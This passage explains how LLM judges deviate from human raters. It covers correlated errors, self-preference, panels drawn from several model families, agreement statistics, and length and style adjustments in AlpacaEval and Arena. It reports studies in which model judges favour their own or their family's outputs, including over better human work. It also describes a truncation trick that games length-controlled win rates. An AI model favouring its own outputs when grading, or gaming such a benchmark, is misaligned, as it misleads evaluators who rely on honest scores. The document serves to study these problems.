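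These figures make the judges look more alike than they are, because the formula also counts errors that cluster on difficult items. Kohli simulated panels of ten people by drawing at random from the hundred human labels for each problem. Although the draws for any given problem were independent, the panels came out as equivalent to only 4.0 to 5.8 independent people, depending on the set. The models therefore seem to do about half as well as people on this measure.

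The formula also treats the majority's label as the only right answer, so Li and colleagues used a second definition that compares the panel's split of votes with the split among people. Suppose 60% of people choose the first label, 30% the second and 10% the third. If m people drawn at random label the item, the expected squared error of their split is (1 − 0.6² − 0.3² − 0.1²)/m, or 0.54/m. A panel that splits 90%, 10% and 0% has a squared error of 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.14, which is about the error expected from four people (0.54/0.14 ≈ 3.9). The researchers averaged the numerator and the denominator of this ratio over all items before dividing.

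Their third definition measures how varied the judges' departures from the human split are, regardless of how close the panel comes to it. It averages the squared correlations between judges' departures, then converts the result into the number of random human labels that would show the same variety.

| Effective size of the 32-judge panel | MNLI | SNLI | αNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent judges, from errors against the majority label | 1.97 | 2.23 | 2.00 |
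| Human labels with the same error in the split of votes | 2.30 | 3.75 | 3.44 |
| Human labels with the same variety of departures | 4.24 | 6.46 | 6.50 |

The second row matters most for an evaluation meant to show how people would vote. The third row is easy to over-read, because judges can be wrong in many different ways and still give a poor estimate when averaged. On a separate task, rating comments for toxicity, a somewhat different panel of 32 scored 1.49 on the second measure and 2.84 on the third. Adding judges would hardly help, since Li and colleagues project that even an unlimited panel would reach only 2.39, 3.99 and 3.66 on the second measure if the additional models resembled the existing ones.

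A constant bias that all the judges share doesn't show up in r, because calculating a correlation removes each judge's average error. If four judges pass 70%, 67%, 65% and 62% of the answers from the chatbot that people pass 60% of the time, their average is 66%. That is six points too high, the same error as the single judge's in the earlier example. If b is the common bias, the expected squared error of a panel's pass rate is b² plus the variance of the average. When b is 6 points and each judge also deviates independently by about 4 points, the typical error is 7.2 points for one judge, 6.1 for nine and 6.0 for 32.

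On ChaosNLI's three sets, a constant bias accounted for only 11.3%, 4.8% and 0.1% of the 32-judge panel's squared error. The rest of the error varied from problem to problem, but much of it remained after averaging because the judges tended to err in the same direction on the same problem.

### Self-preference

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs, or those of its model family, more than their quality warrants. It matters most when a developer's model helps to rank that developer's products. It is hard to tell apart from accurate scoring, because a model that gives its own answers high scores may write good answers.

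Early measurements of self-preference didn't separate bias from real differences in quality. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) describes how Panickssery, Bowman and Feng measured self-preference in 2024 as the gap between a model's scores for its own outputs and its scores for other models' outputs, then studied how that gap relates to a model's ability to recognise its own text.

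The remedy is to compare the judge's lead for its own family with the lead that people give the same outputs. If a judge puts its own answers eight points ahead and people put them five points ahead, the surplus is three points. This assumes that the judge and the people use the scale in the same way, and they often don't. A judge may be more lenient towards everyone, or it may compress the differences that people see. Spiliopoulou and colleagues allow for this with a regression. Leaving out an adjustment for the quality being rated, such as completeness, it has the form

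judge's score = a + β × human score + γ (if the judge wrote the answer) + λ (if another model in its family did) + error

Here a is the judge's leniency, β is how strongly its scores follow people's, γ is its preference for its own answers, and λ is its preference for answers from related models. In the paper's illustration, a is zero, β is 0.8 and γ is 0.25, so an answer that people score at 0.5 gets 0.65 if the judge wrote it and 0.40 if it didn't.

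With these values, raw scores can understate or overstate self-preference. Suppose people give the judge's own answers 0.4 and the others 0.7. The judge gives them 0.57 and 0.56, so it looks impartial even though its self-preference has almost exactly cancelled out a large difference in quality. If people instead give the judge's own answers 0.7 and the others 0.4, the judge gives them 0.81 and 0.32, a gap of 0.49, which is nearly twice the true self-preference.

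Spiliopoulou and colleagues applied the method to nine models from 2023 and 2024, which wrote and judged answers to 596 prompts. Three trained raters also scored each answer. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B underrated its own answers. The GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models in their own families, while the Llama and Mistral judges did not. The effects were small, but good models also scored close together. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were about 0.02 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, roughly the size of the measured self-preference, so the choice of judge could decide which came first.

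Noise in the human scores can exaggerate these estimates by making β too low, so that part of a strong model's real lead is counted as γ. All three raters gave the same score 81% of the time, but their agreement was only modest after correcting for chance. This noise could have inflated the figures for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it is a less convincing explanation for GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model. The researchers also replaced the human scores with scores from judges in an uninvolved model family and found broadly the same pattern.

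A difference in taste between a judge and people can also look like self-preference. If a judge favors markdown more than people do and also writes in markdown, the regression will count as self-preference a bonus that the judge would give any markdown answer. Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that adding length to the regression barely changed the estimates, but they did not adjust for formatting.

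### Familiar text

Judges may favour familiar text, whoever wrote it. A language model assigns each word a probability based on the words before it, and a text has low perplexity when most of those probabilities are high. A model's own outputs have low perplexity for that model. Spiliopoulou and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Stureborg and colleagues in which judges gave higher scores to text with lower perplexity. A judge that does this would seem to prefer its own work even without recognising it.

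Familiarity could explain why judges favour models from the same developer, since those models probably write alike. It fits the Llama results less well, because Llama 3 8B's own text should be more predictable to it than anyone else's, yet it marked that text down, mainly for faithfulness to the source. Familiarity could still be one influence among several. A direct test would check whether a judge still favours its own answers over others that are equally predictable to it. The regression in *Play Favorites* can't test this because it has no term for predictability.

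If the bias comes from authorship, an evaluator can fix it by excluding judges from the model family under test. If it comes from familiarity, judges from other developers may still have some of the bias, because they learned from similar text. Human writing would then be at a disadvantage with nearly every judge.

Recent models seem to undervalue human work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI and found that they preferred their own output to better human work. The tasks come from a collection that Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, describe as regular work at the group, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Staff graded the models' work by hand against the standard they expect of employees, and none of the six met it. The finding goes beyond the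 older studies because the human work that the models passed over was actually better. It doesn't show why the models chose as they did, since a taste for familiar text, or for machine-written text in general, would have the same effect as a preference for their own. It would help to know whether the models also prefer one another's output to the human work.

Greater capability doesn't seem to reduce self-preference. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which more advanced models showed no less self-preference and sometimes more. Soumik, citing the same work, makes the more cautious claim that self-preference does not correlate strongly with a judge's ability.

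### Panels from several model families

The usual remedy for both self-preference and shared errors is a panel of judges from different model families. Spiliopoulou and colleagues recommend one when no human labels are available, and it does dilute favouritism. If one judge in three gives its own family a six-point bonus, the panel's average contains a two-point bonus. Leaving that judge out whenever its family is being tested removes the bonus. Using one judge from each competing family is less reliable, because the bonuses cancel only if they are equal, and in *Play Favorites* they ranged from positive to negative.

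A mixed panel does much less to reduce correlated errors. Kohli found an average correlation of about 0.44 between judges from the same family and 0.39 between judges from different ones. The three most correlated pairs were all from different families: Claude with Gemini (0.60), GPT-4o with Claude (0.59) and Mistral with DeepSeek (0.56). Keeping only the most accurate judge from each of the seven families gave an effective size of 1.93. Seven judges with the full panel's average correlation would have an effective size of 2.09, so this selection slightly reduced the panel's independence. Kohli attributes this to the best judges failing on the same hard items.

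In a broader comparison, Li and colleagues drew 2,000 random panels of nine judges and 2,000 more with at most one judge per model family, then measured how much the judges in each panel varied in their departures from the human split. On MNLI, the median was 3.38 for both types of panel. With mixed families, it rose from 4.51 to 4.62 on SNLI and from 4.47 to 4.58 on αNLI. Rewording the prompt does no better. In Kohli's study, the effective size stayed between 2.15 and 2.18 when the wording or label order changed, and fell to 1.94 when the judges reasoned step by step.

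Averaging across families removes less of a stylistic bias when more of the families share it. The judges that Soumik tested differed widely on length, so a panel would moderate the extremes, but most of them favoured markdown. Four judges, one from each family (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 3.3-70B and GPT-4o), would on average choose the markdown version 76.5% of the time, compared with 57% for people. GPT-4o on its own came much closer to the human rate.

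A panel is also usually more accurate than its average member, but often not more accurate than its best one. In the study by Li and colleagues, the majority vote of the 32 judges was right 68.6%, 86.5% and 93.0% of the time on the three sets, compared with 66.0%, 81.2% and 90.6% for the average judge and 72.0%, 85.3% and 93.5% for the best single judge. Kohli's nine-judge panel beat its best member on only one of three sets, by 0.2 points, and lost by 6.5 and 2.5 points on the others. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, no jury was significantly more accurate than the best judge of its kind.

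Panels are still useful when nobody knows which judge is best. Grok 4.6 had the lowest accuracy of the 32 judges on MNLI and the highest on αNLI, so accuracy on one task does not reliably predict accuracy on another. Kohli suggests that a 2024 study by Verga and colleagues found panels of smaller models so effective because it compared them with a typical judge rather than the best one.

An evaluator who has human labels can choose a panel's judges by their errors instead of by their developers. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two of them. On each of the three ChaosNLI sets and the toxicity task, at least one such change raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points and made the panel's departures from the human split 25% to 56% more varied. The panel's split of votes also came closer to people's. The added judges ranked between 15th and 32nd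 in individual accuracy. The removed judges ranked between first and sixth, but they mostly duplicated one another. Li and colleagues chose and tested these panels on the same items, so the gains on new items would probably be smaller. The method also needs human labels, because a shared error looks the same as a shared correct answer in the judges' votes alone.

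## Measuring how far a judge agrees with people

To find a judge's errors, an evaluator needs items that people have also labelled. Suppose people and a judge both mark 200 of the chatbot's answers. People accept 120 and reject 80. The judge accepts 108 of the 120 and 24 of the 80.

| | People accept | People reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 108 | 24 | 132 |
| Judge rejects | 12 | 56 | 68 |
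| Total | 120 | 80 | 200 |

The judge passes 132 of the 200 answers, or 66%, and people pass 60%, the same gap as in the earlier example.

### Five measures from one table

Raw agreement is the share of answers on which the judge and people give the same verdict. In this example, it is (108 + 56)/200, or 82%. Some of that agreement takes no skill, since a judge that accepted every answer without reading it would agree with people 60% of the time.

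Cohen's kappa allows for agreement by chance. If the judge and people kept their own pass rates but gave out verdicts at random, both would accept an answer with probability 0.66 × 0.60, and both would reject it with probability 0.34 × 0.40. Together that makes 0.532, so

kappa = (0.82 − 0.532) / (1 − 0.532) ≈ 0.62

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

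The other three measures treat the human verdict as correct. Sensitivity is the share of human-accepted answers that the judge accepts, 108/120 = 0.9. Specificity is the share of human-rejected answers that it rejects, 56/80 = 0.7. Youden's J is their sum minus one, or 0.6. The judge that accepts everything has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, so its J is 0.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) explain in *Balanced Accuracy* that J matters most when an evaluator compares systems. If people would accept a share x of a system's answers, this judge accepts 0.9x + 0.3(1 − x), or 0.3 + 0.6x. The slope, 0.6, is J, so two chatbots whose human pass rates are ten points apart will be only six points apart in the judge's ratings. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, two judges marking answers to mathematics and biology questions had J values from 0.09 to 0.67. At 0.09,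 a ten-point difference shrinks to about one point.

### What each measure hides

Raw agreement and kappa don't show whether a judge makes more errors in one direction than the other. A judge that wrongly accepted 18 answers and wrongly rejected 18 would also agree with people 82% of the time, and its kappa would be 0.625 instead of 0.615. But it would pass exactly 60% of the answers, the same share as people. The first judge is biased because it made 24 errors in one direction and 12 in the other, a difference of 12 answers in 200.

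Both measures also depend on how many answers people accept. Suppose the same judge, with the same sensitivity and specificity, marks a better chatbot whose answers people accept 95% of the time. Raw agreement rises from 82% to 89%, while kappa falls from 0.62 to 0.34. The judge's bias also changes from positive to negative. It now passes 87% of the answers, eight points too few, because it still rejects a tenth of the good answers and there are hardly any bad ones to accept by mistake. With these error rates, the bias is zero only when people accept 75% of the answers.

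J stays at 0.6 in both cases, so it doesn't reveal the bias either. Collot and colleagues recommend choosing judges by J or by balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which ranks judges in the same order. In one of their examples, 8.3% of 1,000 responses break a safety rule. Judge A catches 76% of the violations and clears 85% of the harmless responses, while judge B catches 57% and clears 92%. B agrees with the labels more often (90% against 85%), but Collot and colleagues consider A the better judge because its J is higher (0.61 against 0.49).

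Which judge is better depends on the purpose. A would report a violation rate of about 20% and B about 12%, so B is much closer to the truth if the rate is published uncorrected. Even for comparing models, A's advantage is doubtful here. A preserves more of a true difference between models, but its false alarms add noise, and at violation rates near 8% the two effects almost cancel out. A simulation in the same paper gives stronger evidence for J. Across 100,000 random scenarios, selecting a judge by balanced accuracy identified the one that ranked models best 75.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% for raw agreement.

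Reporting sensitivity and specificity separately is safer, and an evaluator needs both to correct the 66%. Both should have error bars. People rejected only 80 of the 200 answers, so the 95% interval for specificity is about 0.60 to 0.80, and the interval for J is about 0.49 to 0.71.

### Scores and rankings

Many judges give scores instead of verdicts, and many datasets have more than two raters. Krippendorff's alpha works in both cases, and also when some ratings are missing. It equals one minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected from shuffling all the ratings among the answers. On an ordered scale, a 2 against a 5 counts as a larger disagreement than a 4 against a 5. For the 200 answers, alpha is 0.61, practically the same as kappa.

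Rank correlations such as Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau measure only whether the judge and people put the answers in the same order. Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Metric Match*, treat them as measures of a judge's reliability alongside alpha. But a judge can correlate perfectly with people and still be biased. Suppose people score five answers 50, 60, 65, 75 and 85, and the judge gives each one ten points more. Both rank correlations and the ordinary (Pearson) correlation are 1, but with a pass mark of 70, people pass two answers and the judge passes four. Alpha drops to 0.74, but random scatter could produce the same figure. The simplest way to see the bias is to subtract people's average score from the judge's.

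A judge's agreement with itself is even weaker evidence that it agrees with people. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had nine people score 300 answers by GPT-2, a very small and old language model, from 0 to 100. The average correlation between two people's scores was 0.967. Two small open-weight judges, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, scored each answer three times. Llama gave the same score each time for 97.3% of the answers and Qwen for 92.3%, but their correlations with the average human score were only 0.275 and 0.340. On average, Llama's scores were 23.0 points above the human scores and Qwen's were 9.5 points above.

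The nine people agreed so closely that rater noise can't explain these gaps. But such close agreement is rare. In *LEXam* (2025), a benchmark of law exams, three legal experts' marks correlated at 0.66 to 0.75. The judges in Tiwari's study are also much weaker than those evaluators use now, so its low correlations may not apply to current judges.

### Agreement between people as a yardstick

When people disagree with one another, no judge can agree with all of them, and 82% agreement might be as high as any person would reach. Evaluators therefore compare how often the judge agrees with people to how often people agree with each other.

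*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), a study that helped to establish model judges, measured how often GPT-4 agreed with people and how often people agreed with each other. GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared six chatbots' answers to the 80 questions in MT-Bench, each of which has a follow-up. Before the follow-ups, GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time, and people agreed with each other 81% of the time.

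These figures leave out ties and cases where GPT-4's choice changed with the order of the answers. When those cases are included and counted as ties, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time, and people agreed with each other 63% of the time. GPT-4 and people agreed about 70% of the time when two chatbots were similarly strong, and nearly always when one was much stronger. Most judges will therefore show high agreement with people on a test with many unequal pairs.

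A judge that agrees with people more than they agree with each other may simply be less noisy than they are. Suppose each rater's accept-or-reject verdict matches the majority view 80% of the time and the judge's matches it 90% of the time, with independent errors. A judge and a rater agree when both match the majority or both depart from it:

judge and rater: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%

two raters: 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%

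This calculation doesn't depend on the direction of the judge's errors. If the majority accepts 60% of the answers and all the judge's errors are wrong acceptances, the judge accepts 70% but still agrees with each rater 74% of the time. Something similar may have happened in MT-Bench, where GPT-4 gave its own answers a 10% higher win rate than people did. Zheng and colleagues had too little data to tell whether this was self-preference.

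Many studies make the comparison less fair still by scoring the judge against a pooled label, such as the raters' median, and people against one another. A judge exactly as good as the raters in the example matches the majority view 80% of the time, while two raters agree 68% of the time, so the judge looks 12 points better than a person. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, correct for this by leaving out each rater in turn and comparing that person with the median of the others. They reanalysed three software-engineering datasets of human ratings of code summaries, descriptions of code changes and code readability. In all three, the judge that the original study reported as best scored below the left-out person overall. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 brought no consistent improvement.

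Judges sometimes seem to beat people on the items people dispute most, which can be an effect of how researchers select those items. An item counts as disputed because its raters disagreed, so their agreement on it is bound to be low, while the judge's rating played no part in the selection. When He and colleagues put a left-out person in the judge's place on disputed code summaries, that person appeared to beat the other raters, as GPT-4 Turbo had.

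### Graders in expert work

In GDPval, OpenAI's automated grader agreed with experts slightly less often than the experts agreed with one another. OpenAI ran a similar check for HealthBench, its test of AI replies to health questions. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) describes HealthBench as 5,000 conversations with 48,562 criteria written by physicians. GPT-4.1 grades whether a reply meets each criterion.

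OpenAI measured the grader's agreement with physicians by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each verdict. The F1 score for a verdict is 2a/(2a + d), where a is the number of items on which both sides gave that verdict and d is the number on which they disagreed. In the 200-answer table, F1 is 216/252 = 0.86 for acceptances and 112/148 = 0.76 for rejections, so macro F1 is 0.81. Like kappa, macro F1 changes with the share of items that people accept.

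Three later studies repeated the HealthBench check. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used GPT-4.1 on 3,000 random examples, and *MeditronFO* (2026) used the open-weight model Gemma 4 31B on 29,511 judgments. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of the benchmark, tested its graders on 52 of the original English cases. The table also covers the business questions in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), the professional tasks in *MKA* (2026), and the clinical tasks in MedHELM, which a jury of models grades. For MedHELM, the table gives the intraclass correlation, which compares the variation between items with the variation between raters.

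| Work graded | Measure | Judge and people | People with each other | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Raw agreement | 66% | 71% | Patwardhan and colleagues |
| HealthBench, GPT-4.1 | Macro F1 | 0.707 | 0.681 | *Does the Citation Matter?* |
| HealthBench, Gemma 4 31B | Macro F1 | 0.698 | 0.672 | *MeditronFO* |
| HealthBench, 52 cases | Macro F1 | 0.667–0.674 | 0.728 | *JHealthBench-L* |
| MedHELM | Intraclass correlation | 0.47 | 0.43 | *EvidenceAgentBench* |
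| Business questions | Scores within ten points | 40% | 46.7% | *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* |
| MKA | Raw agreement | 96.2% | 99.8% | *MKA* |

Model graders scored slightly higher than physicians in the two larger HealthBench studies and lower in the smallest. The physicians' scores are a low standard for comparison. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) argues that physicians disagree with each other on about 22.5% of cases, which limits the score any grader can reach. An F1 of about 0.7 therefore doesn't mean that the grader is wrong 30% of the time.

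A grader that matches physicians can still give incorrect scores. GPT-4.1 and Gemma 4 31B agree with physicians about equally well, but they score the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b differently. When *MeditronFO* used Gemma as the grader, the model scored 6.4 points lower on the part of HealthBench called Consensus than in OpenAI's published results, which used GPT-4.1, but higher on the full benchmark. *MeditronFO* attributes these differences to the graders. If that is right, at least one grader is biased on Consensus and at least one on the full benchmark.

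MKA's criteria are objective, such as whether a computed value is right, and three raters were unanimous on 99.7% of them. The grader agreed with people on 96.2% of verdicts. Its 3.8% disagreement rate is about 19 times the 0.2% rate at which the raters disagreed with each other. Because the raters disagreed so rarely, nearly all of that gap must be the grader's own error.

### Testing whether a judge can replace a rater

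None of these measures has an agreed pass mark. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test with a yes-or-no result. At least three people and the judge label the same 50 to 100 randomly chosen items. The researcher sets one person aside and checks, item by item, whether the judge or that person comes closer to the others' labels.

Suppose three experts label 100 items, and the first expert and the judge are each compared with the other two experts. The judge and the first expert match the other two equally well on 68 items, the expert does better on 20, and the judge does better on 12. The judge is therefore at least as good as the expert on 80% of items, and the expert is at least as good as the judge on 88%. A paired t-test checks whether the expert's 8-point lead is significantly smaller than an allowance, ε, which reflects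 how much cheaper the judge is. The researcher repeats this for each expert and adjusts for running several tests. The judge passes if the lead is significantly smaller than ε for at least half of the experts.

Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers. In the example, the judge beats the first expert at 0.2 (p ≈ 0.02) but not at 0.1. The same labels could therefore justify replacing experts but not crowdworkers. Passing means the judge is not much worse than a typical rater, given what it saves. The choice of ε can decide the result. When Calderon and colleagues varied it for four models, almost all failed below 0.05 and almost all passed above 0.3.

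On the MT-Bench data, none of the six models tested passed in the main experiment, including GPT-4o, a successor to the GPT-4 that had agreed so well with people in 2023. The test was hard to pass because only about two experts had labelled each item, so setting one aside usually left a single person to compare with.

The test can also be too easy when most labels are the same. In SummEval, a dataset of rated summaries, 89% of the human scores for consistency are 5 out of 5. The small model Mistral 7B passed on consistency because it also gave mostly fives, although its scores over the whole dataset had a correlation of only 0.12 with people's. Calderon and colleagues offer a reweighted version of the test for such cases. They also warn that a researcher could choose weak raters to help a judge pass, so readers need to know how well the raters agreed with each other.

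A judge may pass a test of agreement with people and still mark too generously. In *LEXam*, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each won against all three legal experts, but using the lowest mark any model gave each answer worked better than using any single judge, probably because the individual models marked too leniently.

The original test needs the same people to label every item, which rarely happens with crowdworkers or on public voting sites. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) instead needs at least three human labels per item, from anyone. It draws a random sample of the items, with repeats allowed, and picks three human labels for each to form a panel. It forms a second panel by replacing one of the three labels with the judge's, then calculates Krippendorff's alpha for both panels. It repeats this process, 300 times in the paper's experiments, to see how much the results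 vary.

The judge passes if alpha falls by less than a margin in at least about 95% of the repetitions. The margin is a tenth of the human panel's disagreement, which is one minus its alpha. For example, if the human panel's alpha is 0.6, the margin is 0.04, so the mixed panel's alpha may drop to about 0.56.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With step-by-step reasoning, the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. Choosing the best prompt for each combination raised this to 95, though choosing prompts after seeing the results somewhat inflates the count. The task mattered more than the model. Every text model passed on the sentiment of restaurant reviews, and none passed on persuasiveness. On a set of images with known correct labels, 9 combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as people, and 8 of them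 passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

Passing the test tells us little about a judge when people barely agree with one another. In simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass once people's alpha fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. A judge can also pass with all raters combined but fail with some groups of them. Four models passed on DICES-350, a set of safety ratings for chatbot conversations, but only Gemma 3 12B passed in each of 13 demographic groups. The other three failed with Latinx raters.

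Neither test can detect an error that the judge shares with the raters, and both can miss an error that the raters don't share. One example is the judge that matches the majority 90% of the time and errs only by accepting answers the majority rejects. It accepts 70% of the answers, while the majority accepts 60%. Yet if it replaced one of three raters who each match the majority 80% of the time, the panel's alpha would rise from 0.35 to 0.41, and with enough items the judge would pass either test.

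## Adjusting judged scores for length and style

A judge can pass a test of agreement with people and still favor long answers more than they do. An evaluator who suspects that a feature such as length affects the scores too much can adjust them afterwards or change the judge. Both methods require deciding how much of the preference is an error, which is hard because longer answers are sometimes better.

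### Win rates at equal length

The best-known adjustment was made in 2024 for AlpacaEval, an early automated leaderboard. Its judge, based on GPT-4 Turbo, compared each model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline, also GPT-4 Turbo, and gave a probability that it preferred the model's answer. The win rate was the average of these probabilities. Developers could raise a model's win rate just by prompting it for longer answers. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% when it was prompted to be concise and 64.3% when it was prompted to give as much detail as possible.

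Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length. For each model, they fitted a logistic regression to the judge's preferences. With the baseline's own constants folded in, it has the form

log-odds that the judge prefers the model's answer = θ + φ × tanh(d/s) + ψ × γ

The first term, θ, is the model's general lead over the baseline. In the second, d is how much longer the model's answer is than the baseline's, s is the standard deviation of such differences, and φ is the weight of length. The tanh function levels off at 1, giving 0.76 for an answer one standard deviation longer and 0.96 for two, so further length adds little. The third term accounts for the instruction's difficulty, γ, which is estimated from all the models together, and ψ is how strongly this model's results depend on it.

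The length-controlled win rate is the average of the predicted probabilities with the length term set to zero. Suppose the first and third terms add up to 0.1 and φ is 0.5. An answer one standard deviation longer than the baseline's has log-odds of 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.76 = 0.48, or a 62% chance of winning. At equal length, its chance is about 52%.

After this adjustment, prompting GPT-4 Turbo for short or long answers moved its score only between 41.9% and 51.6%. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's human votes rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The gain and the sample are both small, and a bootstrap test gave p = 0.07, but the direction is plausible. Arena's voters may like long answers too, so removing the judge's entire preference for length probably goes too far if the aim is to match them. Still, removing it seems to have brought the ranking closer to theirs than leaving it in.

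The adjustment also made a new way to cheat possible. Dubois and colleagues took a set of GPT-4 answers and cut nearly all of them to a few characters, keeping only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long intact. The judge rejected the fragments, so the raw win rate was 3.7%. But the regression attributed the losses to the answers' short length and predicted a win rate of 25.9% at equal length. A mild penalty on large values of φ reduced this to 12.2% and hardly changed the scores of entries that hadn't been manipulated.

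### Style control on Arena

Arena applies the same idea to human votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced the method, called style control, to explain why GPT-4o mini ranked so high on the site and Claude so low. Style control adds four features to the Bradley–Terry regression, which are length in tokens and counts of markdown headers, bold passages and lists.

*Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, measures the difference in length between two answers by subtracting B's tokens from A's and dividing by the total for both. A gap of 20 tokens therefore counts as 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but as 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40. Of the style features, length had by far the largest coefficient. With style held equal, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet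 and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues later added emojis and emotional tone to the features. The leaderboard history that Arena released in 2026 has rankings with and without style control for text, vision, search and documents, but only one version for web development, images and video. The search leaderboard went back to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model by default because style affected search votes differently from chat votes, according to the *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025) of LMArena, as Arena was then called.

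Style control estimates which answer people would prefer if both had the same length and formatting, instead of which they prefer as written. Because the voters are people, the adjustment removes a preference they actually have rather than correcting a judge's error. The adjusted score suits a developer who wants to know whether a model has become more capable or only wordier. A company choosing a chatbot for its customers may care more about the unadjusted score, since the customers will read the answers with their formatting.

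### How much of the preference to remove

When a judge model replaces human raters, its preference for longer answers is an error only to the extent that it exceeds theirs. Suppose people's scores rise by 0.5 for each unit of length, because longer answers tend to be more complete, and the judge adds a bias of 0.3 per unit. The judge's scores then rise by 0.8 per unit, so regressing them on length and subtracting the fitted effect removes the 0.5 that reflects real quality along with the 0.3 of bias.

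Subtracting the judge's entire length effect can reverse a ranking. Suppose people add 0.5 to a score for each unit of length and the judge adds 0.8. Chatbot A's answers are two units longer than chatbot B's, but B is better by 0.4 in ways unrelated to length. People put A ahead by 2 × 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.6, and the judge puts it ahead by 2 × 0.8 − 0.4 = 1.2. Subtracting the full 0.8 per unit changes A's lead to 1.2 − 1.6 = −0.4, so B wins. Subtracting only the judge's excess of 0.3 per unit leaves A ahead by 0.6, the same as the human result.

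To find the 0.3, the evaluator needs a sample of answers that people have also scored. For each answer, the evaluator subtracts the human score from the judge's and regresses the difference on length. The quality that people recognise appears in both scores and cancels out, which leaves a slope of 0.3. Rater noise widens the margin of error but doesn't shift the slope, as long as it is unrelated to length. If length and the scatter around the fitted line both have a standard deviation of 1, then 100 labelled answers give a standard error of about 0.1.

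This correction removes only the error that length explains. If a judge passes 66% of answers and people pass 60%, adjusting for how much more the judge favors long answers than people do may close only part of the gap. However, the same human-labeled sample can also be used to correct the pass rate without identifying which features cause the gap.

### What comparisons cannot reveal

Without trusted labels, a judge's verdicts may contain no information at all about how to split 0.8 into quality and bias. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove this for the case in which every answer has its own unknown quality. In their model,

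log-odds that the judge prefers a to b = (quality of a − quality of b) + c × (feature of a − feature of b) + κ

Let c be the judge's bias towards a feature such as length, and κ its preference for whichever answer comes first. If each answer's quality rises by δ times its length and c falls by δ, the two changes cancel and every predicted probability stays the same. In the example, a quality slope of 0.5 with a bias of 0.3 fits the verdicts exactly as well as a slope of 0.8 with no bias, or no slope with a bias of 0.8. Xu and colleagues checked this on 48 sets of real verdicts by changing c and refitting the qualities. The fit did not change in any set, even when a set had 26 times as many comparisons. Of c and κ, only κ can be estimated from the verdicts, by showing the judge the same pair in both orders.

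Software will still return a value for c, but that value comes from an assumption. The model that Xu and colleagues studied starts by assuming that quality and length are unrelated, so it counts nearly all of the 0.8 as bias.

AlpacaEval and Arena avoid the exact form of this problem because they estimate one strength per model instead of one quality per answer. A model's answers vary in length, so the regression can compare its long answers with its short ones. This comparison isolates a preference for length only if the long answers are no better than the short ones, and Li and colleagues concede that they may be better. Step-by-step reasoning, for example, can make an answer both longer and more accurate.

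The correction does help when its assumption is roughly true. Xu and colleagues built answers about the Moon from true and false statements and gave half of them extra clauses that sounded authoritative but added no information, so elaboration was unrelated to quality. The judge had to find the five fully correct answers out of 30. With the correction, Llama 3.1 8B's comparisons identified 82% of them instead of 50%, and four other inexpensive judges gained 20 to 27 points. Stronger judges such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 found all five without the correction, though the tests of these models were small. Claude Haiku 4.5, which slightly preferred the plainer answers, did worse with it.

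In simulations, the benefit shrank as the correlation between quality and the feature rose, and eventually the correction did harm. The harm began at a correlation of about 0.45 in one simulation, but at anywhere from 0.22 to 0.60 in others. This threshold was higher when the judge's bias was stronger, so evaluators can't apply a single value to new tasks. The correction also did harm on real data from SummEval, where people gave longer summaries higher scores. Correcting for length lowered the share of the best summaries that the ranking identified from 52% to 43%.

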